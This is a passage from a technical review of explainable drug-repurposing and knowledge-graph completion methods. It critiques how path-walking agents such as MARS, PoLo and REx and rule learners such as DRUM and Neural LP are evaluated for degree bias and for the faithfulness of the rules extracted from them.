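MARS and PoLo avoid that flaw because they rank all the candidates for each drug. The drug's degree can't affect the order, but the candidates' degrees still can. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten of MoA-net's 86 processes share half of the "induces" edges equally and the other 76 share the rest. A fixed list that puts those ten first for every drug would have a Hits@10 of 0.50 and an MRR of about 0.16, compared with about 0.12 and 0.06 for a random order. Reporting the score of such a list for the real MoA-net would be an easy way to show how much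 of an agent's accuracy could come from favoring popular processes.

### MARS and PoLo on the shuffled graph

When DeLong and colleagues trained MARS and PoLo on a shuffled copy of MoA-net, the standard metrics barely changed. They concluded that node degree was largely responsible for the predictions. If so, most of the accuracy on the real graph had little to do with how the drugs work.

The strength of this conclusion depends on which edges they shuffled. They say only that they swapped edges without changing the distribution of node degrees, so it is unclear whether the "induces" edges were shuffled.

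If the shuffle rearranged the protein edges but left the "induces" edges alone, the agent could follow the shared-process pattern as before, since that pattern uses only "induces" edges, and benefit from any real similarity between drugs. The unchanged score would then show that the agent doesn't need the real protein network, but it wouldn't be evidence of degree bias.

If the shuffle also rearranged the "induces" edges, two drugs that share a process would usually do so by chance, so sharing one process would barely help predict whether they share another. But every process would keep its number of edges, so the popular processes would still be the answers to many queries, whether the test used the real links or the shuffled ones. An unchanged score would mean that popularity is enough to explain the agent's accuracy.

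The second reading is more likely, because Zietz and colleagues designed their version of XSwap to shuffle each relation in turn. DeLong and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they shuffled the trimmed graph, so their shuffle can destroy information that an agent uses. But MARS was mostly following protein paths on that graph, so the drop doesn't show whether the shuffle also rearranged the "induces" edges.

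Even on the second reading, the test compares two different agents. The agent trained on the shuffled graph had little except degree to learn from, while the one trained on the real graph might have learned something about real similarities between drugs and reached the same average score by coincidence, gaining some answers that only pharmacology would suggest and losing an equal number of easy ones. Researchers could check this by comparing which queries each agent gets right. They could also check whether the agent trained on the real graph gives nearly every drug the same ranking, with the popular processes at the top, which would make the case for degree bias much stronger.

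DeLong and colleagues say the agent avoids the proteins because it gets lost among them. The shuffle doesn't test this explanation, because the shuffled graph has just as many protein interactions and an agent would get lost there too.

### Associative paths can contain more than degree

Associative paths reflect more than degree bias. Himmelstein and colleagues had already run a similar test on Hetionet, but they shuffled each relation separately, making five shuffled copies of the graph. For each of their 1,206 metapaths, they measured how well the number of matching paths distinguished known treatments from other compound–disease pairs, giving less weight to paths through high-degree nodes. They then subtracted the AUROC on the shuffled graphs from the AUROC on the real one. The difference is the part of a metapath's predictive value that degree can't explain.

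| Path from compound to disease | AUROC gain over shuffled graphs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Shares a pharmacologic class with a compound that treats the disease | 23.3 |
| Resembles a compound that treats the disease | 22.8 |
| Binds a gene associated with the disease | 14.5 |
| Shares a side effect with a compound that treats the disease | 14.0 |
| Lowers the activity of a gene that the disease raises | 1.7 |
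| Raises the activity of a gene that the disease lowers | 1.1 |

The side-effect path does almost as well as the path through a gene associated with the disease, and the two purely associative paths at the top do much better. The paths at the bottom look most like signed mechanisms, because the drug opposes a change the disease makes, yet they add very little. Their weak results may partly reflect the quality of the data on gene activity, but an agent looking for treatments on Hetionet still has a legitimate reason to use associative paths.

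These figures describe the paths, but PoLo's agent may use those paths differently. Himmelstein and colleagues counted all the matching paths between a compound and a disease. The agent follows a limited number and chooses among them with its embeddings, so it could still use a side effect only as a step toward a commonly treated disease. Popularity also has some predictive value on Hetionet, because only 77 of its 137 diseases have a recorded treatment and any path that ends with a "treats" edge avoids the other 60. Retraining PoLo on the shuffled copies of Hetionet would show how much its agent gains from the real links.

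### Removing the inverse edges

The MRR fell below 0.1 when DeLong and colleagues removed MoA-net's inverse edges. Ranking the 86 processes at random would give an MRR of about 0.06, so the agents did little better than guessing.

The result shows that the agents needed backward steps to do well, but it doesn't show which ones. MoA-net has 96,569 edges, each with an inverse, and the shared-process pattern uses only the inverses of the 1,622 "induces" edges. Removing every inverse edge also blocked other associative routes, such as going from one drug to another through a protein that both affect, and prevented the agents from backing out of dead ends. A narrower test would remove only the inverse "induces" edges. If the MRR still collapsed, the agents must have depended on stepping back from a process to a second drug.

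Even then, the explanation would depend on which edges the shuffle rearranged. If it rearranged the "induces" edges, the agents needed a route through a second drug but didn't need the two drugs to have anything real in common. They were probably using the second drug to reach popular processes, and the displayed path would be a poor explanation of any particular prediction. If the shuffle left those edges alone, agents that relied on real similarities between drugs would be expected to produce the same two results. The path would then be a reasonable associative explanation, though still not a mechanistic one. Shuffling only the "induces" edges and retraining the agents would help to decide between these two explanations.

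## Learned rule weights and ways to restore mechanistic paths

Liu and colleagues fixed the scores of PoLo's rules before training, whereas MARS learns its rule weights as the agent trains. DeLong and colleagues wanted these weights to guide the agent towards informative rules and to show researchers afterwards how useful each rule had been. If the weights showed this reliably, researchers could judge each rule's usefulness without retraining the agent with that rule removed.

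### How MARS updates a weight

Each rule's weight starts at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 1. During training, MARS measures how often a pattern of edges appears on walks that end at a correct process and compares this with an expected frequency. The ratio of the two frequencies determines the weight update, and a setting called α controls the update's size.

DeLong and colleagues tested two versions. MARS-naive raises a rule's weight according to how often walks follow the whole rule. The two-hop version also gives credit for partial matches. It splits each rule into overlapping fragments of two consecutive edges, so "upregulates, interacts, interacts, participates" has three fragments. The rule's score is the product of the fragments' ratios:

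score = (observed₁ / expected₁) × (observed₂ / expected₂) × (observed₃ / expected₃)

Suppose ten walks have succeeded, five by following "downregulates, interacts, participates" and five by following the longer rule above. Together, these walks contain 25 fragments. The six rules on MoA-net contain six different fragments, and for this example we assume that each has an expected frequency of 1/6.

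| Fragment | Count | Observed frequency | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| downregulates, interacts | 5 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| upregulates, interacts | 5 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| interacts, interacts | 5 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| interacts, participates | 10 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| downregulates, participates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| upregulates, participates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The longer rule scores 1.2 × 1.2 × 2.4 = 3.46. Now assume the simplest update that fits the description:

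new weight = old weight + α × (score − 1)

With α = 0.001, the longer rule's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5025 and would reach the limit of 1 after about 200 such updates in a row. The weights of the two shortest rules fall to 0.499. With α = 0.1, the largest value that DeLong and colleagues tried, the longer rule's weight would rise to 0.75 in one update.

The scores for all six rules expose a side effect of giving partial credit.

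| Rule | Successful walks | Two-hop score |
|---|---|---|
| downregulates, interacts, participates | 5 | 2.88 |
| upregulates, interacts, participates | 0 | 2.88 |
| downregulates, interacts, interacts, participates | 0 | 3.46 |
| upregulates, interacts, interacts, participates | 5 | 3.46 |
| downregulates, participates | 0 | 0 |
| upregulates, participates | 0 | 0 |

Two rules that no walk followed score as high as the two that the agent used, because all their fragments occur in other rules. The weights are therefore not a reliable record of what the agent did. Scoring rules this way may still be a sensible way to train an agent, since a rule whose parts all work is worth exploring.

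The pseudocode published by DeLong and colleagues divides a raw count by a reciprocal, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of frequencies. In the example, the longer rule's fragments would have values of 30, 30 and 60, and their product would be 54,000 instead of 3.46. Even with α = 0.001, the weight would immediately reach its upper limit. Any fragment that occurred would also have a value of at least 1, so extra fragments would tend to raise the scores of longer rules. The published weights show the opposite pattern, so the working code probably normalizes the counts somewhere.

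### Why long rules may get low weights

DeLong and colleagues took the low weights of rules with two protein interactions in a row as a sign that the agent avoids the protein network. But the formula may partly explain the low weights, because it multiplies three ratios for the longest rules and uses only one for the shortest.

Multiplying the ratios penalizes length only if the fragments are less common than expected, which depends on what else the agent does. Three ratios of 0.8 multiply to 0.51, but three ratios of 1.2 multiply to 1.73.

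An agent might use all six rules equally, with one successful walk for each, and also make 24 successful walks that follow the shared-process pattern, whose fragments belong to no listed rule. If MARS calculates frequencies over all the fragments on successful walks, the 24 extra walks cut every ratio to a fifth of what it would be without them.

| Length of rule | Score, rule-following walks only | Score, with 24 shared-process walks |
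|---|---|---|
| Two edges | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Three edges | 2 | 0.08 |
| Four edges | 2 | 0.016 |

The agent uses each rule as often in the second column as in the first, yet the weights of the longest rules fall from joint highest to lowest by a wide margin. The full MoA-net resembles the second column, because most of its recorded paths followed the shared-process pattern. The low weights could therefore appear even if the agent did not particularly avoid long rules. If MARS counts only the fragments of listed rules, the first column applies and this explanation fails.

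One way to correct for length is to use the geometric mean of the ratios, the square root of the product for two fragments and the cube root for three. In the second case this gives 0.10, 0.28 and 0.25, so the longest rules no longer rank lowest. The weights from MARS-naive would also help, since that version counts whole rules. If the longest rules had low weights there too, it would be much more likely that the agent really used them less.

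DeLong and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the product treats the fragments as independent when they may not be. A correct joint probability would need the probability of each fragment given the ones before it, which becomes more complex for longer rules, so they present the score as an approximation. Neighbouring fragments are necessarily related because they share an edge. For example, a walk that has completed "upregulates, interacts" has already taken the first step of "interacts, interacts".

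The agent may still have had trouble navigating the protein nodes. Its poor scores without inverse edges are better evidence of this, and they don't depend on the rule weights.

### Whether the weights are faithful

A faithful weight would measure how much a rule contributed to the agent's predictions. MARS's weights also set the agent's next reward, so they are not independent measurements of that contribution. With λ = 10, a successful walk that follows a rule receives a reward of 6 when the rule's weight is 0.5 and 7 when it is 0.6. The higher reward encourages the agent to use the rule more, which produces more successful walks that follow it and can raise the weight again.

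Two equally useful rules could therefore end up with different weights because one happened to do better early in training. Chance should favour different rules in different runs, however, and DeLong and colleagues found the same low weights for long rules across five runs. The feedback could still favour rules that are easy to find early in training in every run, even if other rules would have worked better after more training.

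An associative walk can also raise the weight of a mechanistic rule. For example, a successful walk can go from a drug to a protein, to a process, back to a second drug and on to the correct process. Its first two edges, "upregulates, participates", are the whole body of one of the six rules. If MARS counts fragments wherever they occur, this rule gets credit for a correct answer that the agent reached through another drug.

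The weights also cover only the listed rules. On the full MoA-net, the six weighted rules together account for a minority of the recorded paths, and the shared-process pattern has no weight. Researchers who saw only the weights would not learn that the agent mostly used associative paths. DeLong and colleagues discovered this from the paths themselves and from the low pruned scores.

It is also unclear how much learning the weights affects training. The best value of α for both versions of MARS on the trimmed graph was 0.001, the smallest of the three tested, so the agents did best when the weights changed most slowly. One control would keep every weight at 0.5 throughout training and leave all other settings the same. Another would take the final weights from one run, randomly reassign them to different rules, and train a new agent with them. If the new agent's use of the rules followed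 the reassigned weights, the weights would be guiding it, but if it used the rules as before, the weights would be closer to a passive record.

### Trimming the protein network

DeLong and colleagues also changed the graph to make mechanistic paths easier to find. Their program limits the number of edges of each type to a chosen maximum by repeatedly removing edges between the nodes with the highest degree. With a maximum of 10,000, it removes only protein interactions, which fall from 86,786 to 10,000 and then make up about half of the remaining edges. They call the resulting graph MoA-net-10k.

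Trimming the graph reduces a protein's average number of onward interactions from nine to about one. By the earlier rough calculation, the number of three-protein chains that start from a typical drug falls from about 1,100 to about 15, so an agent is much more likely to try the useful ones.

DeLong and colleagues first trained PoLo and both versions of MARS on the trimmed graph without inverse edges. All three did much better than on the full graph without inverse edges, which supports the idea that the agents had been getting lost.

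But trimming also left many drug-process links with no directed path of at most four edges from the drug to the process. The program dropped those links, which shrank the validation and test sets from about 324 links each to 100 and 90. To check whether the smaller test set explained the better scores, DeLong and colleagues sampled 100 test links on the full graph and found that scores stayed low. This control accounts for the size of the test set but not for how the links were selected. Every surviving link has a mechanistic path in the small graph, so these links may be easier to predict than a random sample. A stricter control would test agents from the full graph on the surviving links.

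### Results with the inverse edges restored

A stronger test of the repair is whether an agent keeps to mechanistic paths when associative ones are available. DeLong and colleagues therefore put the inverse edges back into MoA-net-10k and retrained the agents. As a baseline without any agent or training, they also ranked processes by counting the paths that match the six rules. Paths with high-degree nodes count for less in this baseline. For each end of an edge, the path's contribution is multiplied by d^−0.4, where d is the degree at that end, so a degree of 100 cuts the contribution to about 16%.

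| Method | Standard MRR | Pruned MRR | Standard Hits@10 | Pruned Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.450 | – | 0.660 | – |
| PoLo | 0.387 | 0.198 | 0.606 | 0.228 |
| MARS-naive | 0.433 | 0.229 | 0.664 | 0.238 |
| MARS, two-hop | 0.395 | 0.535 | 0.684 | 0.788 |
| Path counts | – | 0.508 | – | 0.780 |

PoLo and MARS-naive returned to using unlisted paths. PoLo's pruned Hits@3 and Hits@10 are both 0.228. So for about 77% of queries, no rule-following path put the right process in the top ten, and when one did, the process was always in the top three. Most of PoLo's correct answers must have come from other paths.

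Two-hop MARS, by contrast, learned to find mechanistic paths. Its rule-following paths put the right process in the top ten for 79% of queries. Pruning, which removes only paths that match no rule, also raises its Hits@1 from 0.230 to 0.394, so the removed paths must often have put a wrong process first. The agent still used these paths after training, so getting the better ranking requires filtering them out afterward.

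Without the filter, two-hop MARS has a lower MRR than MARS-naive and MINERVA, and the lowest Hits@1 of the four agents. The advantage of the two-hop version is therefore in finding good mechanistic paths, not in overall accuracy. All four agents still beat PairRE, the best of the five embedding models, which had an MRR of 0.271.

The two-hop formula may not be the only reason for the high pruned scores. DeLong and colleagues tuned each system separately and settled on λ = 10 for two-hop MARS but λ = 5 for the other two rule-guided agents. At the starting weight, the larger bonus raises the hit-rate advantage an associative path needs from 3.5 times to six times. PoLo also used a smaller network and half as many training walks per query as either version of MARS. Running MARS-naive with λ = 10 would show how much of the difference comes from the larger bonus.

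Path counting comes close to two-hop MARS. Its pruned MRR is 0.027 lower, and its Hits@10 is less than one percentage point lower. The gap in Hits@3 is larger (0.560 against 0.644), but it amounts to only eight or nine of the roughly 100 test queries. DeLong and colleagues report that two-hop MARS has significantly higher pruned scores than the other path agents, with adjusted p-values between 0.01 and 0.03. Their tests leave out path counting, and they compare sets of training runs, so they don't account for the small number of queries.

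Path counting also has the advantage that a complete list of the paths and their contributions explains its ranking exactly, because each score is the sum of those contributions. MARS, by contrast, still ranks processes with a neural network, even after a filter has limited it to rule-following paths. DeLong and colleagues consider it a limitation that path counting can use only the listed rules. This matters for predicting as many links as possible, but less for finding mechanisms of the listed kinds.

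### The shuffled graph and the discarded edges

When DeLong and colleagues shuffled the trimmed graph, MoA-net-10k, the scores of two-hop MARS fell sharply. They conclude that the model's predictions on the unshuffled trimmed graph depended on more than node degree, unlike its predictions on the full graph.

They ran this test only for two-hop MARS, so it can't show whether the weight updates or the trimming caused the difference. If PoLo's scores also fell on the shuffled version, trimming alone would be enough to explain it. The choice of test links may also have contributed. Each link has a mechanistic path of at most four edges in the real trimmed graph, but shuffling can break those paths. Unless the researchers reselected the links after shuffling, the broken paths alone would cause an agent that follows mechanistic paths to find fewer correct answers.

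Trimming removes nearly 90% of the protein interactions in MoA-net and about 80% of all its edges, excluding inverses. It starts with interactions between the best-connected proteins, but some of those proteins are central to how cells work, and a drug's true mechanism may pass through two of them. Two-hop MARS recovered the known mechanism for all 33 drug–process pairs that had one and remained in the test set, but the test set no longer included pairs whose paths trimming had destroyed.

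DeLong and colleagues acknowledge that this approach wastes information. For denser graphs, they suggest merging similar high-degree nodes, or using biological knowledge to choose which edges to remove, for example by identifying "promiscuous" proteins, which interact with many molecules.

### Rewarding specific nodes

Trimming deletes connections between busy nodes, whereas REx uses a reward that discourages the agent from visiting them. The reward multiplies two factors, which Nunes and colleagues call fidelity and relevance. Fidelity is 1 if the path reaches the disease and 0 if it doesn't, which makes it much weaker than faithfulness. On the small graph, the walk from drug A through nausea and drug B to disease X has a fidelity of 1, and so does any other path that ends at X. REx can also take its proposed treatments from a different model, in which case reaching the disease doesn't show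 why that model proposed them.

Relevance is based on each node's information content, −log(degree / number of triples), averaged first over the two nodes of each edge and then over the path's edges. Nunes and colleagues give an example of a path they want to avoid: sunitinib is an antineoplastic agent, antineoplastic agents treat cancer, and renal cancer is a kind of cancer. Every step is true, but the path would fit almost any cancer drug. "Cancer" has many edges, so it lowers the path's relevance.

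But this measure can also favour an associative path. In Hetionet, a gene with the average degree of 123 has an information content of about 9.8 (using natural logarithms), while a side effect recorded for only 24 compounds would have about 11.4.

Nunes and colleagues use a refined version that reduces this disadvantage. It groups similar entities into clusters, so that splitting one concept into several near-duplicates doesn't distort the degrees. It also counts only edges of the relevant type, so a gene that takes part in many processes but binds few compounds can count as specific on a "binds" edge.

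The reward's pull towards specific paths is also weak compared with the bonus in MARS. An associative path earns more on average if

pₐ / pₘ > relevanceₘ / relevanceₐ

where pₐ and pₘ are again the hit rates. With the small graph's values of 1.49 for the path through protein P and 1.36 for the path through nausea, the side-effect path would earn more if it hit only about 10% more often.

Nunes and colleagues report that REx clearly favors side-effect paths on Hetionet. On OREGANO, most of its paths go through genes, and on PrimeKG, a graph built for precision medicine, many are chains of drugs and the diseases they are indicated for. The reward was the same on all three graphs, so whether the explanations are mechanistic seems to depend more on the graph than on the reward.

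The accuracy results are better.

| Method | Hetionet MRR | PrimeKG MRR | OREGANO MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.370 | 0.359 | 0.220 |
| PoLo | 0.402 | 0.344 | 0.259 |
| REx without relevance | 0.392 | 0.376 | 0.244 |
| REx without relevance or early stopping | 0.404 | 0.369 | 0.209 |
| REx | 0.427 | 0.376 | 0.278 |

REx has the highest MRR on Hetionet and OREGANO, but removing relevance from the reward makes no difference on PrimeKG. On Hetionet, the version of REx with neither relevance nor early stopping scores 0.034 higher than MINERVA, which is more than half of the full model's lead. This version and MINERVA are both rewarded only for reaching the answer, so some of the improvement must come from other differences in training or from chance. Chance is possible because the standard deviations across runs were as high as 0.028.

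The score also depends on the choice of measure. With the simple information content defined above, REx scored 0.391 on Hetionet, almost the same as with no relevance term. Clustering without separating the relations lowered the score to 0.370. Only the version that both clusters entities and counts edges by relation reached 0.427. The results therefore don't support a general claim that avoiding high-degree nodes improves predictions.

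Nunes and colleagues compared REx's paths on Hetionet with the metapaths that Himmelstein and colleagues had identified as predictive, and eight types of path matched. Nunes and colleagues describe Himmelstein's metapaths as key mechanisms, but the side-effect path is among them, so a match can't show that a path is mechanistic in the sense used here.

REx's method of building its final explanation creates another gap between the explanation and the prediction. REx groups the paths for a proposed treatment by metapath, selects the path with the highest information content from each group, and merges the selected paths into a small graph. On Hetionet there are about 12 relevant paths per treatment. Because REx selects paths for their specificity rather than the probability the agent assigned to them, the explanation may omit the path that did most to raise the disease in the ranking.

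### Rewarding links to a disease's symptoms

A rule cannot distinguish between two paths with the same metapath. In Hetionet, a disease has about 94 associated genes on average, and the rule "the compound binds a gene associated with the disease" fits a path through any of them that the compound binds. *Explainable Drug Repurposing in Context via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stork, Tiddi and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCo, another extension of MINERVA. CoCo is meant to help the agent choose among such genes by using the disease's phenotype, which here means its symptoms.

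Stork and colleagues first mined rules that link symptoms to other entities. One rule, with a confidence of 0.33, is that diseases associated with the gene ATP7B present with ataxia telangiectasia. Hetionet lists ataxia telangiectasia as a symptom of ovarian cancer, so a path from ovarian cancer through ATP7B gains 0.33. The path's coherence, PC, is the sum of all such confidences for the entities on it. The reward is

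R = 1[right type] + 3 × 1[hit] + 2 × 1[right type] × PC

"Right type" means that the agent ends at a drug or a disease, whichever the query asks for. With a coherence of 0.33, a path to a wrong drug receives a reward of 1.66 and a path to a right one receives 4.66. MARS gives its bonus only for correct answers, but accuracy fell when Stork and colleagues tried that. Rewarding wrong answers gives the agent more to learn from early in training, but it risks rewarding coherence for its own sake, since a wrong answer with a coherence of 1.5 receives as much as a right answer with none.

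CoCo and MINERVA were both trained on a version of Hetionet without the "resembles" and "palliates" edges. Removing these edges blocks some associative paths directly. Because both models used the same reduced graph, the comparison tests only the new reward. For four-step walks, 57% of CoCo's correct predictions had a path with some coherence, compared with 46% of MINERVA's. Accuracy was almost identical, with an MRR of 0.134 for both. For two-step walks, the difference in coherence was smaller and varied widely between runs.

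The reward therefore changed the paths without making the predictions worse. It is less clear that it made the paths better, because Stork and colleagues measured quality with the same coherence score that they rewarded. The threshold for coherence is also low. The almost five million rules they mined link an average symptom to about 2,850 entities, and nearly half of MINERVA's correct paths met the threshold without any reward for coherence. Plausibility ratings from four domain experts did not differ significantly between the two systems' paths.

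The added knowledge is also associative. A mined rule records that a gene and a symptom tend to occur with the same diseases, not that the gene causes the symptom, and it relies on Hetionet listing symptoms correctly. The experts pointed out, for example, that ataxia telangiectasia is an inherited disease, not a symptom of ovarian cancer. Stork and colleagues suggest adding metapaths to the reward to make longer paths more plausible. An agent trained this way could learn the order of the steps from the metapaths and use the symptoms to choose among the genes. It would still need better evidence about which genes cause which symptoms before its paths could count as mechanisms.

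## When rules extracted from a neural model match its predictions

A path-walking agent chooses edges partly by the embeddings of particular entities, so a list of rules can't fully explain its rankings. Neural LP and DRUM learn weights for relations but not for entities, so it should be possible to translate the whole model into rules. Yet the rules that researchers usually extract from these models account for only a small share of the predictions.

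### How Neural LP and DRUM score a candidate

Both models count paths. For each relation, they store a table with a row and a column for every entity and a 1 wherever the graph links the row's entity to the column's entity by that relation. Multiplying the "inhibits" table by the "drives" table gives the number of inhibits–drives paths between every pair of entities. The small graph has one such path from drug A to disease X, through protein P. Multiplying the tables for "causes", its inverse and "treats" gives two paths from A to X, one through drug B and one through drug D.

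The model in *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) learns a weight for each relation at each step of a chain, and multiplies these step weights to get the chain's weight. If "inhibits" has a weight of 0.8 at the first step and "drives" has 0.5 at the second, the chain's weight is 0.4. To score a pair of entities, the model multiplies each chain's weight by the number of paths between them that follow the chain, and adds up the results. Hetionet has 24 relations, so chains of three need only 72 step weights, while a separate weight for every chain would take 13,824. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues point out that a model can't usefully learn so many weights from so few examples, and Hetionet has only 755 known treatments.

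Because of this saving, the model can't learn some pairs of chains without also giving weight to mixtures of them. To learn "inhibits, drives" and "resembles, treats", it must give weight to "inhibits" and "resembles" at the first step and to "drives" and "treats" at the second, so "inhibits, treats" and "resembles, drives" get weight too. The first mixed chain is harmless in a drug graph, because proteins don't treat anything. But in a graph of family relations, where every entity is a person, most mixed chains match something. Sadeghian and colleagues proved that at least one mixed chain must have a weight as high as the weaker of the two intended chains. They trace Neural LP's errors to this limitation. One of Neural LP's top three rules for "son" was that if B is A's brother, B is A's son.

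DRUM reduces the problem by adding up several sub-models, each with its own step weights:

score(x, y) = entry (x, y) of Σⱼ Πᵢ (Σₖ aⱼᵢₖ Mₖ)

Here Mₖ is the table for relation k, and aⱼᵢₖ is that relation's weight at step i in sub-model j. An extra relation links each entity to itself, which lets the model use shorter chains, much as PoLo's agent can by staying at its current entity. With enough sub-models, DRUM can represent any set of chains with any weights, without adding unwanted mixtures of those chains.

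Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to read each model's ranked rules until they found a wrong one. The students accepted DRUM's first five rules for "father" and first ten for "sister", compared with Neural LP's first two and first three. For "uncle", they accepted the first six rules from both models. But the students were judging whether the rules are true of families, which tests plausibility. If Neural LP does give weight to the rule about brothers and sons, a faithful list has to include it.

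### Soundness and completeness

To extract rules from either model, researchers calculate the weight of each chain and keep the chains whose weight exceeds an extraction threshold, γ. The model itself predicts a fact when the fact's score exceeds a prediction threshold, β. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, asked how the two sets of conclusions compare. For any graph D, let M(D) be the facts that the model predicts and R(D) the facts that the rules derive. Then

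the rules are sound if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D

the rules are complete if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D

and they are faithful if they are both. The words "for every D" make this a demanding standard, since the rules must match the model on graphs that nobody has tested. In another way it asks for less than Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of faithfulness, because it compares only the outputs. Two programs can agree on every input and still work differently. For Neural LP and DRUM this matters less, because their scores are literally sums over chains.

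Both kinds of failure can occur in the small graph. Suppose β is 0.5, and a trained DRUM model gives the side-effect chain (causes, causes⁻¹, treats) a weight of 0.4 and every other chain a weight of zero.

| Candidate | Matching paths | Score | Does the model predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, treats, X) | Through B and through D | 0.8 | Yes |
| (A, treats, Y) | Through C | 0.4 | No |

With an extraction threshold of 0.5, no chain qualifies, so the list of rules is empty. It is incomplete because it can't explain why the model predicts X. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds the side-effect rule, which derives X. But the rule also derives Y, which the model rejects, so the list is now unsound. Different rules can add up in the same way. In another graph, one path through a side effect and one through a protein, each worth 0.4, would together get a disease past the threshold, though neither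 would alone.

The example also shows how counting paths can produce degree bias. All four drugs cause nausea, so the model gives each the same scores, 0.8 for X and 0.4 for Y. X ranks first for every drug only because two drugs treat it and one treats Y.

Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the extracted rules are sound if no weight is negative and γ is at least as high as β. A single match of any extracted rule then takes the score past β, and other paths cannot lower it. Completeness is harder to guarantee, and they proved that for some Neural LP models no set of ordinary rules is faithful, however the rules are found.

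Their argument also applies to the small graph. If drugs B and D are merged into one drug, any rules that derived (A, treats, X) still derive it, as long as they don't mention D by name, because their bodies still match. But the two paths become one, so the model's score falls to 0.4. The score depends on how many times a rule's body matches, whereas an ordinary rule only needs one match. Writing the body twice doesn't force the rule to find two matches, because both copies can match the same drug.

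On real benchmarks, most predictions depend on this kind of addition. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on 12 graphs drawn from FB15k-237, NELL-995 and WN18RR, and set γ equal to β. The extracted rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted on the FB15k-237 and NELL-995 graphs, and typically between 5% and 30% on the WN18RR graphs. This is partly because Neural LP computes the weight of a three-step chain by multiplying seven numbers, most of them below 0.5. Since 0.5⁷ is about 0.008, few chains can pass even a threshold of 0.01 on their own.

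In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) proved that some DRUM models also have no faithful set of ordinary rules. In their experiments on the same 12 graphs, with chains of at most two steps, the extracted rules covered less than 7% of the predictions at every threshold they tried.

### Longer rules or simpler models

One remedy is to let the rules count. Wang and colleagues add conditions that two entities must be different. For the nausea model, the faithful rule is

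treats(Drug₁, Disease) ← causes(Drug₁, S₁) ∧ causes(Drug₂, S₁) ∧ treats(Drug₂, Disease) ∧ causes(Drug₁, S₂) ∧ causes(Drug₃, S₂) ∧ treats(Drug₃, Disease) ∧ (S₁ ≠ S₂ or Drug₂ ≠ Drug₃)

Under this rule, a drug treats a disease if at least two different side-effect paths connect them. Wang and colleagues proved that rules of this form can represent any DRUM model faithfully, but the rules can become extremely long. A chain with a weight of 0.4 needs two copies to exceed 0.5, while one with a weight of 0.01 needs 51, which for a three-step chain means a rule body of 153 edges. The extraction program must also consider every combination of copies of different chains, which is impractical for most graphs.

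A version that needs less computation handles one graph at a time. For each fact the model predicts, it builds a rule from the paths that connect the two entities. These rules are sound on every graph, but they are guaranteed to cover the model's predictions only on the graph they came from. The program took less than three minutes on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rules with so many conditions may be hard to interpret, which would defeat much of the purpose of extracting them.

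The other remedy, used by Tena Cucala and colleagues, is to replace the sums in Neural LP with maximums, so that a fact's score is the weight of the highest-weighted chain connecting the two entities. Each prediction then depends on one rule, and the chains with weights above β form a faithful list. In the nausea example, X and Y would both score 0.4, and X would no longer benefit from having a second treatment. This removes one source of degree bias, although a disease with many treatments is still easier to reach. The modified Neural LP classified facts about as accurately as the original on the 12 graphs.

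Wang and colleagues tried two restricted versions of DRUM. MMDRUM uses maximums throughout, so its rules are single chains. It can't learn, for example, that people are citizens of a country if they were born there *and* live there. SMDRUM uses maximums within each sub-model but still sums across them, so a rule can combine several chains. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted facts that are true) and recall (the share of true facts that the model predicts).

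| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 (four graphs) | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| NELL-995 (four graphs) | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| WN18RR (four graphs) | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Family (one graph) | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

MMDRUM's low average on NELL-995 comes from a single graph, where it scored 31.9 and DRUM scored 85.4. On the other three, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other. The loss on WN18RR is more consistent. MMDRUM's precision there ranged from 37% to 68%, while DRUM's was above 93% on all four graphs, so the model accepted many more false facts without counting. The loss of accuracy from requiring a faithful list of short rules therefore ranges from none to large, depending on the graph.

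SMDRUM is a compromise, but its longer rules are not always informative. On the family graph, one such rule is that x is y's sister if x is the sister of both y's sister and someone whose brother is y. Wang and colleagues consider many of these rules irrelevant and take them as a sign of overfitting.

### When several rules support one answer

A program such as AnyBURL, which mines rules and applies them directly, needs no extraction, because the rules are the model. But several rules often predict the same fact, and the program has to combine their confidences into one score. Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion*, compare the usual methods. The simplest takes the maximum confidence. Another, called noisy-or, treats the rules as independent pieces of evidence:

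score = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ)

The choice between taking the maximum rule confidence and combining confidences with noisy-or can reverse a ranking. For example, using confidences from PoLo's list, suppose only the pharmacologic-class rule (0.446) predicts one disease, while five weaker rules (0.265, 0.184, 0.182, 0.169 and 0.143) predict a second. The maximum ranks the first disease higher, by 0.446 to 0.265, but noisy-or ranks the second higher, by 0.65 to 0.446. If a program used noisy-or but displayed only the best rule for each disease, a pharmacologist would see a rule with a confidence of 0.265 beside the top answer and one with 0.446 beside the runner-up. The displayed rule would have contributed to the top answer's score, but it wouldn't explain why that answer ranked first.

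Noisy-or and taking the maximum both make assumptions that aren't very realistic. Noisy-or treats the rules as independent, but two of the five weaker rules infer that a compound treats what a similar compound treats, one of them through an extra "resembles" edge. These two rules will often rest on the same facts, so noisy-or counts some evidence twice. Betz and colleagues proved that taking the maximum amounts to the opposite assumption, that the rules are as strongly correlated as their confidences allow. Whenever a weaker rule is right, the strongest rule is then right too, so the weaker one adds nothing.

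Betz and colleagues also tested noisy-or over only the five most confident rules, as a compromise, and a version of the maximum that breaks ties by comparing the next-best rules. The table shows the MRR of each method on two general-knowledge graphs, using the same AnyBURL rules for every method.

| Method | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|
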